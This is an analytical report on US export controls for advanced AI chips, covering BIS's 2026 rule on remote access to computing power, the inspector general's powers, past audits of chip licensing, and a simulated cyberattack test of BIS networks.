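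BIS responded with an interim final rule, meaning it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo. The group contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

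The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. An H200 has about 15,800 TPP, so it takes roughly 760 of them to cross the threshold (758 by Nvidia's more exact figure). The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. Lawyers at WilmerHale consider the threshold low and note that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

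BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether an operator must also add together separate customers. The answer can determine whether a supplier needs a licence. For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H200s in the same building, each is well below 12 million TPP, but together they use about 12.7 million.

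The definition also appears to count chips rather than hours of use, so renting 800 H200s for a week would cross the threshold while renting 700 for five years wouldn't. A Chinese company could apparently also stay under the threshold by renting 700 from each of several unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model on chips spread out like this, but it could run many smaller jobs.

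BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, if the data centre uses the computing power for nothing else and someone files a report with BIS. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

### What suppliers and data centres must check

Under the EAR, a supplier "knows" about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of that use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The November rule also requires suppliers to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, and to keep records of the answers, so suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking. BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't provide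 enough information and the supplier doesn't resolve the doubt before the sale.

These checks have to go beyond the data centre's direct customers. Suppose an operator in Japan rents 1,000 H200s to a Japanese software company, which uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing. Holland & Knight notes that BIS would require a licence if the supplier had reason to know of the arrangement. The supplier may therefore need the operator to provide information about its customers' clients, which the operator's existing contracts may not let it obtain.

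The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though the chips haven't moved. The data centre then needs its own licence. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement, according to the National Law Review (2026). The supplier's copy of the warning would be useful evidence in a later case against the data centre.

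Companies also can't avoid the safeguards just by building the chips into foreign-made servers. The EAR often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company can't use that exemption for these chips if it knows of a forbidden use.

Under these safeguards, BIS controls remote access by regulating the chips and what their owners do with them. The Remote Access Security Act would regulate the access itself. Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the act to a larger bill. The amendment would change ECRA to define remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection. With that definition, BIS wouldn't have to call a new rental contract a transfer of chips.

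### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that filing an application by then isn't enough. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline even if BIS decided on time. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

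BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal. It reads the older "for an entity" control as covering cases where a company from a listed country bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and BIS's earlier advice on cloud services and its support for the Remote Access Security Act are good reasons to doubt them. In BIS's favour, the advice concerned renting out cloud services, while the older control concerned shipping chips on a Chinese company's behalf. BIS's enforcement files from 2024 and 2025 could help establish whether it believed at the time that such shipments needed licences. If it did, the files should contain some sign that it pursued them or told its staff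 how to.

### Five more countries and the end of advance approval

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It reviews these applications case by case, taking into account how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved recipients.

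Recipients in the five countries don't need a licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must report the shipments to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review, each report must name the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these reports to choose sites for inspection. The reports don't show who later rents the chips, although the 12 million threshold also applies to American-owned data centres.

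BIS threatened governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the United States might restrict their imports or require licences for more of their chip purchases. The threat could make foreign governments more willing to inspect data centres, but the penalties would also hurt honest buyers.

At the same time, BIS abolished a scheme for approving data centres in advance. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) had created the scheme in October 2024 to speed up exports to trusted operators. Once BIS approved an operator as a validated end user, suppliers could send it controlled chips without a separate licence for each sale. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS promised a "thorough" review and might demand detailed information about an operator's customers and security. The host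 country also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

The Diffusion Rule later split the scheme in two, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could seek a single approval to build data centres in most of the world, while other companies could seek approval for particular locations. The November rule removed both versions but kept the older, general programme for validated end users.

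The worldwide licence requirement has also ended, so many data centres have little use for advance approval. For example, a data centre in Germany with no Chinese customers generally doesn't need a licence for its chips. Under the old scheme, BIS examined an operator's customers and security before the chips arrived. The new rule leaves this to the supplier unless something else triggers a licence.

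### Who checks what, and when

Before export, the laboratory tests the chips, and BIS and the other departments review the application. The reviewers can screen the named users against intelligence, compare the exporter's sales figures with earlier applications, and demand better security. Under the November rule, they can do this only when a supplier or data centre applies for a licence.

After export, officials can visit the customer and count the chips. A visit gives good evidence about resale and physical security, at least on that day, but much weaker evidence about remote access, because an officer can't tell who is using a rack of H200s by looking at it. To find out, BIS would need the operator's contracts, customer files and usage logs, and someone able to judge whether they are complete. Companies that supply the five countries also send monthly reports after shipment, but BIS still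 needs other evidence to check them against.

BIS relies on the exporter's word for the remaining safeguards unless it decides to investigate. These include the promises about foundry capacity and American orders, the customer's screening of its users, and the limits on sharing trained models. The exporter often relies in turn on the word of a customer that wants the chips. A false certification can bring penalties, but that gives exporters a reason to be careful only if someone is likely to discover it.

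The November rule relies even more on the supplier's word, because the supplier first decides whether it needs a licence. If it concludes that a data centre in Japan will stay below 12 million TPP, it ships the chips without applying to BIS and keeps its notes. BIS therefore has no licence file for an inspector general to check.

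## What an inspector general may examine, and what follows from a finding

An auditor reviewing how BIS handled a chip sale can read the licence file, related emails and any other Commerce Department records that bear on the decision. Congress granted this access in the Inspector General Act of 1978, now chapter 4 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. The act gives inspectors general strong powers to investigate but very few to make changes.

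Under the act, the OIG audits and investigates the department's programmes and keeps the Secretary and Congress "fully and currently informed" of problems. The inspector general reports to Secretary Lutnick and is under his general supervision, which he can delegate only to the department's second-ranking official. Audits of BIS are therefore outside Under Secretary Kessler's authority. The act forbids Lutnick to stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, but the President can remove an inspector general.

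### Records and witnesses

The U.S. Code entitles an inspector general to "timely access to all records" available to the department and related to its programmes. Another law can restrict this access only if it expressly mentions the inspector general. ECRA's confidentiality rule keeps licensing information from the public, but the OIG still reviewed 76 approved applications in its earlier audit.

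The OIG's right of access covers whatever Commerce holds, including documents from elsewhere. If Defense objected in writing to a sale in Shanghai, the OIG can read the objection in BIS's file. Under the act's wording, it could also read an email from the White House to Lutnick about the same licence, although the White House might claim executive privilege.

An inspector general can subpoena documents from people and companies outside the federal government and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The OIG could subpoena Nvidia's shipment totals or its notes of a call with Kessler. It would probably get little from a Chinese cloud company that has no business in the United States.

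The OIG can subpoena documents and objects, but it can't compel testimony. It can take a sworn statement from anyone willing to give one. A separate provision of the U.S. Code allows the Defense Department's inspector general to compel testimony.

Current employees still have good reason to talk, since they can lose their jobs. The Commerce Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an employee of the department's ocean and weather agency who interfered with a law enforcement operation and then "lacked candor" in an interview with investigators. The department put the employee on leave, and the employee resigned. Former officials have much less to lose by refusing an interview, which is a serious gap at BIS because it has lost many experienced people. Some former officials may want to talk, and the act forbids the OIG to reveal a whistleblower's identity to Congress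 or the public without consent.

Officials can also obstruct an audit illegally. The OIG found that senior officials at the FirstNet Authority, a Commerce body that oversees a communications network for emergency services, had altered and withheld documents, intimidated staff who spoke to auditors and retaliated against an employee who cooperated. It referred the case to the Justice Department in March 2024 and again in July, but the department declined each referral the day it received it. By the time the OIG closed its investigation in December 2025, several of the people involved had left Commerce.

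An inspector general who thinks an official has unreasonably refused a request for information must report this to the Secretary, which isn't much help if the Secretary is behind the refusal. Under an amendment of December 2022, the inspector general must also notify the responsible committees of Congress if the information still hasn't arrived 30 days later.

An inspector general needs the Attorney General's permission to see grand jury material, the evidence that prosecutors put before a secret panel of citizens when seeking charges. The Attorney General has 15 days to decide, and can refuse if access would probably interfere with a criminal investigation or significantly harm American trade. This could restrict a review of how BIS handled Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, because the Justice Department took over the criminal side of that case.

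### Audits, evaluations, investigations and alerts

Suppose a BIS employee tells the OIG that officials approved chip sales without the certifications that the January rule requires. The OIG could respond with any of four kinds of work.

| Type | Purpose | Standard of evidence | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Compare a programme with laws, rules or other criteria | "Sufficient, appropriate evidence", under government auditing standards | Report with findings and recommendations |
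| Evaluation | Assess how a programme works, often with a more flexible method | Evidence that meets inspectors general's shared standards for evaluations | Report with findings and recommendations |
| Investigation | Establish whether a person or company broke a law or rule | Usually "more likely than not" for misconduct; proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Report to managers or referral to prosecutors |
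| Management alert | Warn of a serious risk while other work continues | Evidence gathered so far | Short memo |

Inspectors general can treat missing paperwork as a finding in either an audit or an evaluation. For example, the Census Bureau said it had used an innovative, data-driven method to choose the sites for a 2026 test, but it couldn't produce documents to support this. The Commerce Department OIG reported that it could not verify how the bureau had chosen the sites and recommended better documentation. The OIG could make a similar finding and recommendation about a chip licence whose file doesn't explain the quantity approved, though that wouldn't show that the quantity was wrong.

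The OIG's investigators would handle a question about whether someone's financial interests influenced a licence. With the Attorney General's authorisation, they can carry guns, make arrests and execute search warrants. An inspector general who finds reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a federal crime must promptly tell the Attorney General. Prosecutors then decide whether to bring a case.

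The OIG's hotline handled 477 contacts in the six months to March 2026, and the OIG sent 142 of them to the department's own managers. In the same period, the OIG referred 12 people or organisations to the Justice Department for possible prosecution and recorded one conviction.

The result of an investigation also depends on who has to prove what. In January 2026 the OIG closed a case in which an employee claimed that a senior official had retaliated against them for giving the OIG information. The OIG called the claim unsubstantiated because the agency had shown, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way if the employee had not given the information.

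Auditors who find a serious risk can issue a management alert before they finish the audit. Arthur Scott, the OIG's assistant inspector general for audit and evaluation, did this during an audit of how BIS was responding to China's use of civilian technology for its military. *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023) raised concerns about "deemed exports", which occur when a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS treats this as an export to the person's home country. The October 2022 chip rule exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirements, so an American chipmaker could share the technology with a Chinese engineer in California without asking BIS.

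Scott's alert pointed out the gap in the rule and said that BIS relied partly on companies' own controls without checking whether they worked. It didn't report that any technology had leaked. A finished audit should offer stronger evidence, but waiting for that evidence would have left BIS unaware of the auditors' concern for another year.

The alert also shows how close an inspector general can come to questioning policy. BIS had adopted the exemption after discussions with the National Security Council, and Defense, State and Energy had cleared it. They thought that requiring licences could damage American companies' technological lead. Scott acknowledged all this and didn't ask BIS to reverse the decision. He could warn that the policy was dangerous, but he directed his advice at how BIS carried it out, suggesting that it consider a plan to reduce the risk.

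### From announcement to report

The Commerce Department OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists 23 projects, 11 of them required by a law, a regulation or the terms of special funding. The OIG chose the other 12, mainly according to risk. It also considers hotline complaints and requests from Congress, but a letter from a few members doesn't oblige it to act. Only one project, a discretionary review of BIS's oversight of chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, was specifically about BIS. The OIG said it expected to add projects during the year.

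The OIG begins a project by sending the agency a memo that states the project's objective, and it announces the project on its website. The objective can limit what the auditors examine. If it is to determine whether BIS set up adequate oversight of the buyers, the auditors may never look into who decided to approve the sales.

Auditors then collect records, interview staff and often examine a sample of files. They send the agency a draft so the agency can correct mistakes and say whether it accepts the recommendations. The same happens with an alert, but faster. Scott's team told BIS about its concerns on 11 August 2023 and sent a draft on 18 September. They discussed it twice that week, and the OIG published the alert on 4 October after making some changes. An agency can use its review of the draft to soften the report, but the review can also catch errors before publication.

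Some OIG projects end without a report. In 2024 the OIG began auditing how another Commerce agency chose the winners of grants for regional technology hubs. It suspended the audit in February 2025 while the agency moved its grant data, then dropped it that December after learning of further delays to the grants. So the OIG could announce a review of chip licences and never publish any findings.

When a recommendation is final, the U.S. Code requires the inspector general to send it to the Secretary, the responsible committees and anyone whose request prompted it. The OIG must also post it online within three days, unless another law prevents publication. If an audit or evaluation names a company, the company has 30 days from publication to send a written reply, which the OIG must attach to the online version. A company that refused to help the auditors loses this right.

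### What happens to a recommendation

The agency usually has about 60 days after the report to submit an action plan. For instance, the OIG published an evaluation of a weather satellite on 5 March 2026 and expected the plan by 4 May. Once the agency has agreed to a recommendation and the OIG has approved the plan, the OIG calls the recommendation "resolved", even though the agency may not have fixed anything yet.

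At the end of March 2026, BIS had 14 recommendations that were resolved but not implemented. Thirteen came from a June 2025 evaluation of how BIS detected and responded to cyberattacks. The other dated from January 2023 and concerned its law enforcement work. Across the department, agencies had not implemented 142 (22%) of the 641 recommendations the OIG had made since fiscal 2020.

The law also requires the head of the department to decide how to respond to an audit within six months of the report and to complete the promised action within 12. If the department misses the second deadline, the inspector general lists the unfinished work in twice-yearly reports to Congress until the department completes it. There is no fine or other penalty.

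The audit behind Scott's alert shows how little the deadlines can achieve. It ended in September 2024 with one recommendation. BIS submitted an action plan that November and discussed it with the OIG in January and March 2025. BIS then paused further work while it assessed how the administration's "America First" trade policy affected its decisions on deemed exports. By the end of March 2026, a year after the six-month deadline, the OIG still hadn't approved a plan.

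BIS could also have rejected the recommendation. If a department formally responds that no action is necessary, the law immediately treats the matter as complete. The inspector general can object publicly and tell Congress, but can't suspend a licence, change a condition or punish anyone at BIS.

The Secretary also can't make the OIG do BIS's job, because the U.S. Code forbids a department head to transfer "program operating responsibilities" to an inspector general. Lutnick couldn't, for example, put the OIG in charge of BIS's routine inspections of data centres in the Gulf. The rule protects the OIG's independence, since an office that ran the inspections would have to audit its own work.

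Agencies still act on some recommendations, particularly those they can carry out without abandoning a policy they care about. After an April 2025 audit of pandemic loans, the Commerce Department ended one award and recovered $515,696. If an auditor finds that BIS has no system for recording buyers' reports, BIS might build one. A recommendation to slow approvals that the President favours would probably have much less effect.

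An inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the Secretary immediately. The Secretary must send the report to the responsible congressional committees within seven days and may add comments. The inspector general might use this procedure if, for example, auditors found that BIS was letting chips go to a buyer it knew was a military laboratory. The committees would learn of the problem within days rather than at the end of a long audit, and they could hold hearings or change the law.

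### What the OIG can publish

Auditors may examine much more information than they can publish. The Inspector General Act doesn't authorise them to publish information that another law specifically bars from disclosure, that an executive order keeps secret for defence or foreign policy reasons, or that is part of an ongoing criminal investigation.

ECRA's confidentiality rule protects licence applications, licences and the information companies supply with them. The Commerce Secretary can waive the rule in the national interest, so the OIG may need permission from the head of the department it is auditing to publish protected details. Without permission, it could report that 12 of 40 sampled applications lacked a required certification (invented figures), but probably couldn't name the buyers or describe the sales in enough detail to identify them.

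Because BIS and the other departments use intelligence to judge buyers, a public report may also have to leave out classified evidence that made a sale look dangerous or safe. Readers might then see a finding that BIS "did not fully consider available information" without learning what the information was.

A department may also object to the release of material that isn't classified. In January 2026 the OIG finished an evaluation of how the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, handled cyberattacks. The department claimed that the evaluation was "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive but unclassified material, and shouldn't be made public. The OIG didn't publish the evaluation, but disclosed its existence and the department's objection in a semiannual report.

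These restrictions mainly limit what the public can see. Except for tax records, nothing in the act allows anyone to withhold information from Congress. Committees can therefore ask for details that the public version leaves out, although they may have to handle those details under their own secrecy rules.

### Who can halt a review

The heads of Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security can stop their inspectors general from conducting certain reviews that involve sensitive information. At Treasury, according to the U.S. Code, this includes intelligence matters and anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Treasury Secretary can use the power even after a review has begun, and can also block a subpoena or access to the information.

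The U.S. Code has separate sections for the departments whose heads can intervene in an inspector general's work, but none for Commerce, so the general ban on interference applies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick couldn't lawfully stop an audit of chip licences by declaring it a threat to national security, though he could still argue that parts of the report should remain secret.

According to BIS, the Treasury helped write the November 2026 rule on remote access. The Treasury's inspector general could examine the department's part in the rule, but the Treasury Secretary could halt that work if it required protected information.

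### Other departments and the White House

An inspector general examines the programmes of one department, but several departments review export licences. If State recommended approval of the Shanghai sale in a single line, Commerce's OIG would find the line in BIS's file, but couldn't audit State to learn whether anyone there had studied the buyer. It could ask State for this information. The act requires other federal agencies to provide information only when this is practicable and no law or regulation of theirs forbids it, which leaves them a good deal of room to refuse.

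The White House is harder to investigate because the Inspector General Act doesn't give it an inspector general. If Commerce officials say they approved a sale on the President's instructions, the OIG can look for the instruction in Commerce's records and ask who received it, but it can't audit the discussions that led to the instruction. Congress would have to investigate those itself, and a President can resist by claiming privilege.

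### The joint reviews of export controls

Inspectors general have worked together before when responsibility was divided among agencies. In August 1998 the chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State, the Treasury and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to examine export licensing for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. He wanted to know whether the government's practices were consistent with its national security and foreign policy aims. They reported in June 1999.

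Congress then made joint reviews an annual duty in section 1402 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000. The law named the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, although the Commerce Department OIG (2001) also listed those of the Treasury and the CIA among the participants. The inspectors general had to assess whether export controls and counterintelligence measures were good enough to keep sensitive American technology from countries and organisations of concern.

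The inspectors general had to report by 30 March each year from 2000 to 2007, according to the Energy Department OIG's *Inspection of the Department of Energy’s Automated Export Control System* (2001). That makes eight reports, though the Defense Department OIG (2000) told the Senate that there would be seven. A working group of staff from the offices coordinated the reviews. Each inspector general examined their own department, and the offices also issued a combined report.

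The first review, in March 2000, covered deemed exports, including the controls on foreign visitors to government and contractor sites. The second covered the lists of goods that need licences. For the second, the Defense Department OIG's *DoD Involvement in the Review and Revision of the Commerce Control List* (2001) examined the Pentagon's part in revising the lists, and the Energy Department OIG's *Inspection of the Department of Energy’s Role in the Commerce Control List* (2001) examined Energy's. Together, the offices could follow one process through several departments, which Commerce's OIG can't do alone.

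The annual deadline left little time for some reviews. Congress passed the law in October 1999, less than six months before the first review was due. In September 2001, the Commerce Department OIG said it hadn't had time for a full assessment of export enforcement and planned to do one in fiscal 2002. The reviews also didn't settle every problem they examined. The first covered deemed exports, which were also the subject of Scott's alert 23 years later.

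In 2000, the Defense Department OIG told the Senate that the government needed to pay more attention to the cumulative effect of exports, though it admitted that the analysis would be hard to organise and staff. This concern applies directly to AI chips. A licensing officer may reasonably conclude that 5,000 chips for one company pose little risk, but someone also has to consider what Chinese companies could do with all of the nearly 879,000 chips that BIS licensed for them. Each department might assume that another is doing so.

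A new joint review could use much the same method, since Clinton's 1995 order already governed licensing during the earlier reviews. The inspectors general could compare what Defense's analysts thought of a sale with what Defense told BIS, and check whether State or Energy had looked at it. They would need the Treasury's inspector general for the November 2026 rule, and would still have no right to the White House's files. The review wouldn't require a new law, since the 1999 report began with a request from one Senate chairman.

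## What the inspector general found in licence files and licensing systems

The OIG's main recent audit of how BIS approves exports to China covers licences from before the first AI chip controls. During that audit, the OIG also questioned a gap in the chip rules. A later evaluation found serious weaknesses in the computer networks where BIS keeps sensitive licensing data.

### How the auditors checked 76 approvals

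In October 2022 the OIG began an audit of what BIS was doing about "military-civilian fusion", China's strategy of removing the barriers between its civilian and military industries. Nobody in Congress had asked for it. Almost two years later, Commerce OIG's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reported no breach of the EAR in a random sample of 76 approvals, drawn from 17,801 approvals for China dated 1 October 2017 to 30 September 2022.

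For each application, the inspector general's staff read the documents in BIS's processing system and interviewed the licensing officer who handled it. They then checked the file against eight steps that BIS's manual requires of its officers. The last column of the table below lists problems a file could have and still pass.

| Step | What the auditors looked for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
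| Completeness | Entries for the item, its classification, use, quantity and price | The entries could be false |
| Parties | A code showing that enforcement staff had validated each name and address | Someone else could control the company |
| Classification | A match between the item's description and the control list | The exporter could ship something else |
| End use | A stated use that is normal in the industry | The buyer could have another use in mind |
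| End user | Permission for each party to receive the item, according to government screening lists | The buyer could be a front for a listed company |
| Enforcement advice | Differences between the officer's recommendation and that of enforcement staff | Both could have missed the same warning sign |
| Other departments | Referral to every department that had to review the application | A department could have barely read it |
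| Senior review | Review by a senior licensing officer | The review could have been superficial |

These are good tests of agency compliance, but a dangerous sale could still pass them. Suppose a company in Shanghai applies for electronic equipment for a car factory but plans to give it to the army. If the company isn't on any list and car factories normally use such equipment, the file could pass all eight steps.

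The Commerce OIG concluded more broadly that the approval process was "adequate in reducing the risk" of inappropriate approvals that could help China's military. That conclusion is reasonable if it means officers didn't skip the safeguards. To find out how well those safeguards worked, the auditors would have needed evidence about the buyers that wasn't in the files. Visits after shipment can supply some of that evidence, and a later audit, Commerce OIG (2026), examined them.

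The sample also included only approvals. BIS decided 24,048 applications for exports to China during the five years, but the auditors didn't test whether it had wrongly refused any or taken too long over them.

Their published tests also did not cover what happened to conditions other departments wanted. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that in June 2025 GAO recommended that BIS consult those departments before removing licence conditions they had agreed on, even if BIS considered the conditions redundant. A file could therefore show that BIS had correctly referred an application to Defense while the final licence lacked a condition that Defense thought it had secured.

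### What 76 clean files can rule out

Finding no errors in 76 files doesn't mean that there were none in 17,801. If BIS had wrongly approved 1% of the applications, a random sample of 76 would have had a 47% chance of missing every one of them. The chance is 0.99 multiplied by itself 76 times. It falls quickly as errors become more common:

| Share of approvals that broke the rules | Number among 17,801 | Chance that 76 random files include none |
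|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89 | 68% |
| 1% | 178 | 47% |
| 2% | 356 | 22% |
| 3.9% | 694 | 5% |
| 5% | 890 | 2% |

Statisticians often use the 5% row as a cut-off. With 95% confidence, the sample rules out an error rate above about 3.9%. That rate would mean nearly 700 wrongly approved licences, but this is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit on the error rate to 1%, the auditors would have needed about 300 files without errors.

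The Commerce OIG reported a much more precise result, with a margin of error of "plus or minus 0 percentage points" at 90% confidence. Taken literally, this would mean that BIS made no errors in any of the 17,801 approvals. The figure probably comes from the standard formula for the margin of error, which is 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at 90% confidence, where p is the share of errors in the sample and n is the number of files. The formula doesn't work when p is zero, because it then gives a margin of zero for a sample of any size, even a single file.

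The auditors had planned for a margin of error of no more than 10 percentage points, which is enough to show whether errors are widespread. By the same formula, a simple random sample of 68 files would keep within that margin even in the worst case, when half of all files contain errors. A sample of this size could not be relied on to detect rare mistakes.

The 3.9% limit is also a little too low because of how the OIG chose its sample. The sample was random, but the auditors deliberately took extra applications for Hong Kong and for groups of countries that included China. They used weights to correct for this in their estimates, but the extra files still left fewer to represent ordinary applications for mainland China. The report doesn't give the split, but if 30 of the 76 files had come from the two special groups, the other 46 could rule out only an error rate above 6.3% among ordinary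 applications.

All these calculations require random selection. If BIS had chosen the 76 files, or the auditors had picked the ones easiest to find, we could have inferred almost nothing from the result about the other 17,725.

### Why the result says little about AI chips

The last approvals in the sample date from 30 September 2022, and the first chip controls took effect on 7 October, so none of the 76 officers' decisions could have applied those controls or the certifications that BIS introduced for H200s in 2026. The audit also came before the staff changes and closer political control that insiders described in 2026. It is decent evidence that licensing officers followed their manual at the time, but it doesn't show whether BIS handles AI chip licences properly now.

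An auditor could still use its method, adding the January rule's certifications to the eight steps and checking when each certification arrived. The interviews would be harder to repeat, because at least 15 licensing officers have left BIS.

The OIG might not need to sample, though, because BIS expected the January rule to bring in about 100 applications a year, few enough for it to read them all. Even a sample would be much more informative if it covered most of the files. If the OIG read 76 out of 100 and found no errors, it could be more than 95% confident that the other 24 contained no more than two errors.

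Reading every file would also avoid treating all licences as equally important. An error rate counts a mistaken approval of a few laboratory instruments the same as a mistaken approval of 75,000 AI chips, the number BIS has licensed for Alibaba. If the OIG did use a sample, it should include the largest sales.

### Chip technology in the hands of foreign employees

While the audit was under way, Arthur Scott's team found a risk that couldn't appear in any licence file, because BIS didn't require a licence. Scott's October alert, Commerce OIG's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023), concerned the technology and software behind advanced chips and supercomputers, such as the information needed to develop or produce them.

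A company normally needs a licence for a deemed export if it would need one to send the same technology to the foreign employee's home country. BIS determines that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian.

The October 2022 rule exempted deemed exports but not ordinary ones. Under the rule, a company could show its chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence, but either of them would need one to send the designs to Shanghai.

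BIS can count 5,000 chips in a data centre, unlike the copies of a design that an engineer has memorised or photographed, which nobody can count. A leaked design could also help China make its own chips, though China would still need the factories and equipment.

### BIS's reasons for the exemption

BIS and the departments that approved the rule thought that the benefits of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese nationals would illegally send technology home. In 2023 BIS asked for public comments on the exemption, and most supported it, according to the Commerce OIG. Commenters warned that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt projects.

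BIS also argued that companies have good reasons of their own to protect the technology, because a leak could ruin the business. Violations can bring criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, or an administrative fine, which in 2023 was $353,534 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

In its proposed edits to the draft audit, BIS added that the government already screens visa applicants for the risk of illegal technology transfer, and that a licence requirement wouldn't stop a determined employee from breaking the law.

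A licence can't physically prevent an engineer from copying a file, but requiring one gives BIS information about the people who will get access and a chance to refuse or set conditions. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a chip doesn't want a competitor to get the design, but it may still pay too little attention to military uses. It may also prefer to keep quiet about a leak.

BIS's record with deemed export licences complicates the case for requiring more of them. In 2002 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department set up a programme to monitor whether companies, universities and agencies met the security conditions on these licences. Nine years later, according to the Commerce OIG's alert, GAO found that the department still had no such programme. In 2022 GAO reported that BIS hadn't fully assessed which universities were most at risk of unauthorised transfers. A senior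 BIS official told the OIG that the bureau had since carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the OIG didn't verify this.

If BIS had required licences for the new chip technology but not checked on the companies afterwards, the licences might have achieved little. This supports both BIS's view that the exemption weakened security less than it appears to and the OIG's view that somebody should be checking the companies.

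### How far the OIG questioned the rule

BIS at first declined to draw up the plan that the alert had suggested, citing its policy reasons and public support for the exemption. The Commerce OIG replied in the 2024 audit that the public comments were mostly about whether to keep the exemption. BIS hadn't asked the public whether the exemption should come with a plan.

The audit then made the suggestion a formal recommendation that BIS "take proactive actions", such as making a comprehensive plan, to minimise the risk of unauthorised releases to China. BIS could have followed it without ending the exemption, for example by visiting ten chip companies a year to check whether their access controls worked.

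Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, responded to the draft in August 2024. He wrote that BIS was planning more outreach to chip companies but did not say whether he agreed. A week later, BIS emailed the auditors to say it accepted the recommendation.

BIS also tried to soften the report. The draft said that BIS "relies in part" on companies' internal processes to track foreign nationals' access to the technology. BIS proposed saying instead that it "recognizes" that companies have processes for vetting foreign employees. This change would have hidden how much BIS depended on controls it didn't check. The auditors kept their wording and rejected most of the other edits.

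Outreach such as a seminar can teach a company what the law requires, but BIS still won't know whether the company complies. The OIG welcomed the outreach and asked for measurable steps in the action plan. BIS later put the work on hold while it reconsidered the underlying policy.

The Commerce OIG maintained throughout that it wasn't disputing the decision to exempt deemed exports. BIS could fairly reply that its officials and the National Security Council had considered the risk and accepted it, so a demand to reduce the risk partly reopened their decision. But BIS had defended the exemption by saying that companies protect their technology, and it had no systematic way of knowing how well they did. An inspector general can reasonably ask for evidence on that point without taking a position on the exemption itself.

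The OIG's evidence also had limits. The finished audit, like the alert, reported no leak, and the auditors didn't test any company's controls. They established that BIS lacked assurance that the technology was safe, but didn't establish that it was unsafe.

### A simulated attack on BIS's networks

To test BIS's computer security, the OIG's evaluators acted like an intruder already inside the bureau's networks, or like a disloyal employee, and checked whether BIS would notice and respond. A few trusted people at BIS and the department helped coordinate the test, which was part of an evaluation that ran from May 2024 to April 2025. The evaluators used invented records when they tried to take data out.

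Commerce OIG's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that BIS did badly when evaluators tested three of its networks. BIS detected none of the evaluators' activity on one network. On the other two, it noticed nothing until the evaluators deliberately set off its alarms, about nine days after they had started. BIS staff then responded but failed to remove the simulated intruders completely.

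The evaluators extracted more than 100,000 invented records, including fake passport and Social Security numbers. BIS discovered this four days later, when it analysed the incident. The evaluators also found weak or default passwords on 847 of 6,638 accounts, or 13%. Three employees had stored all or part of their login details for a classified system on an unclassified network. The department considered this risk low because the accounts were inactive or the passwords had expired.

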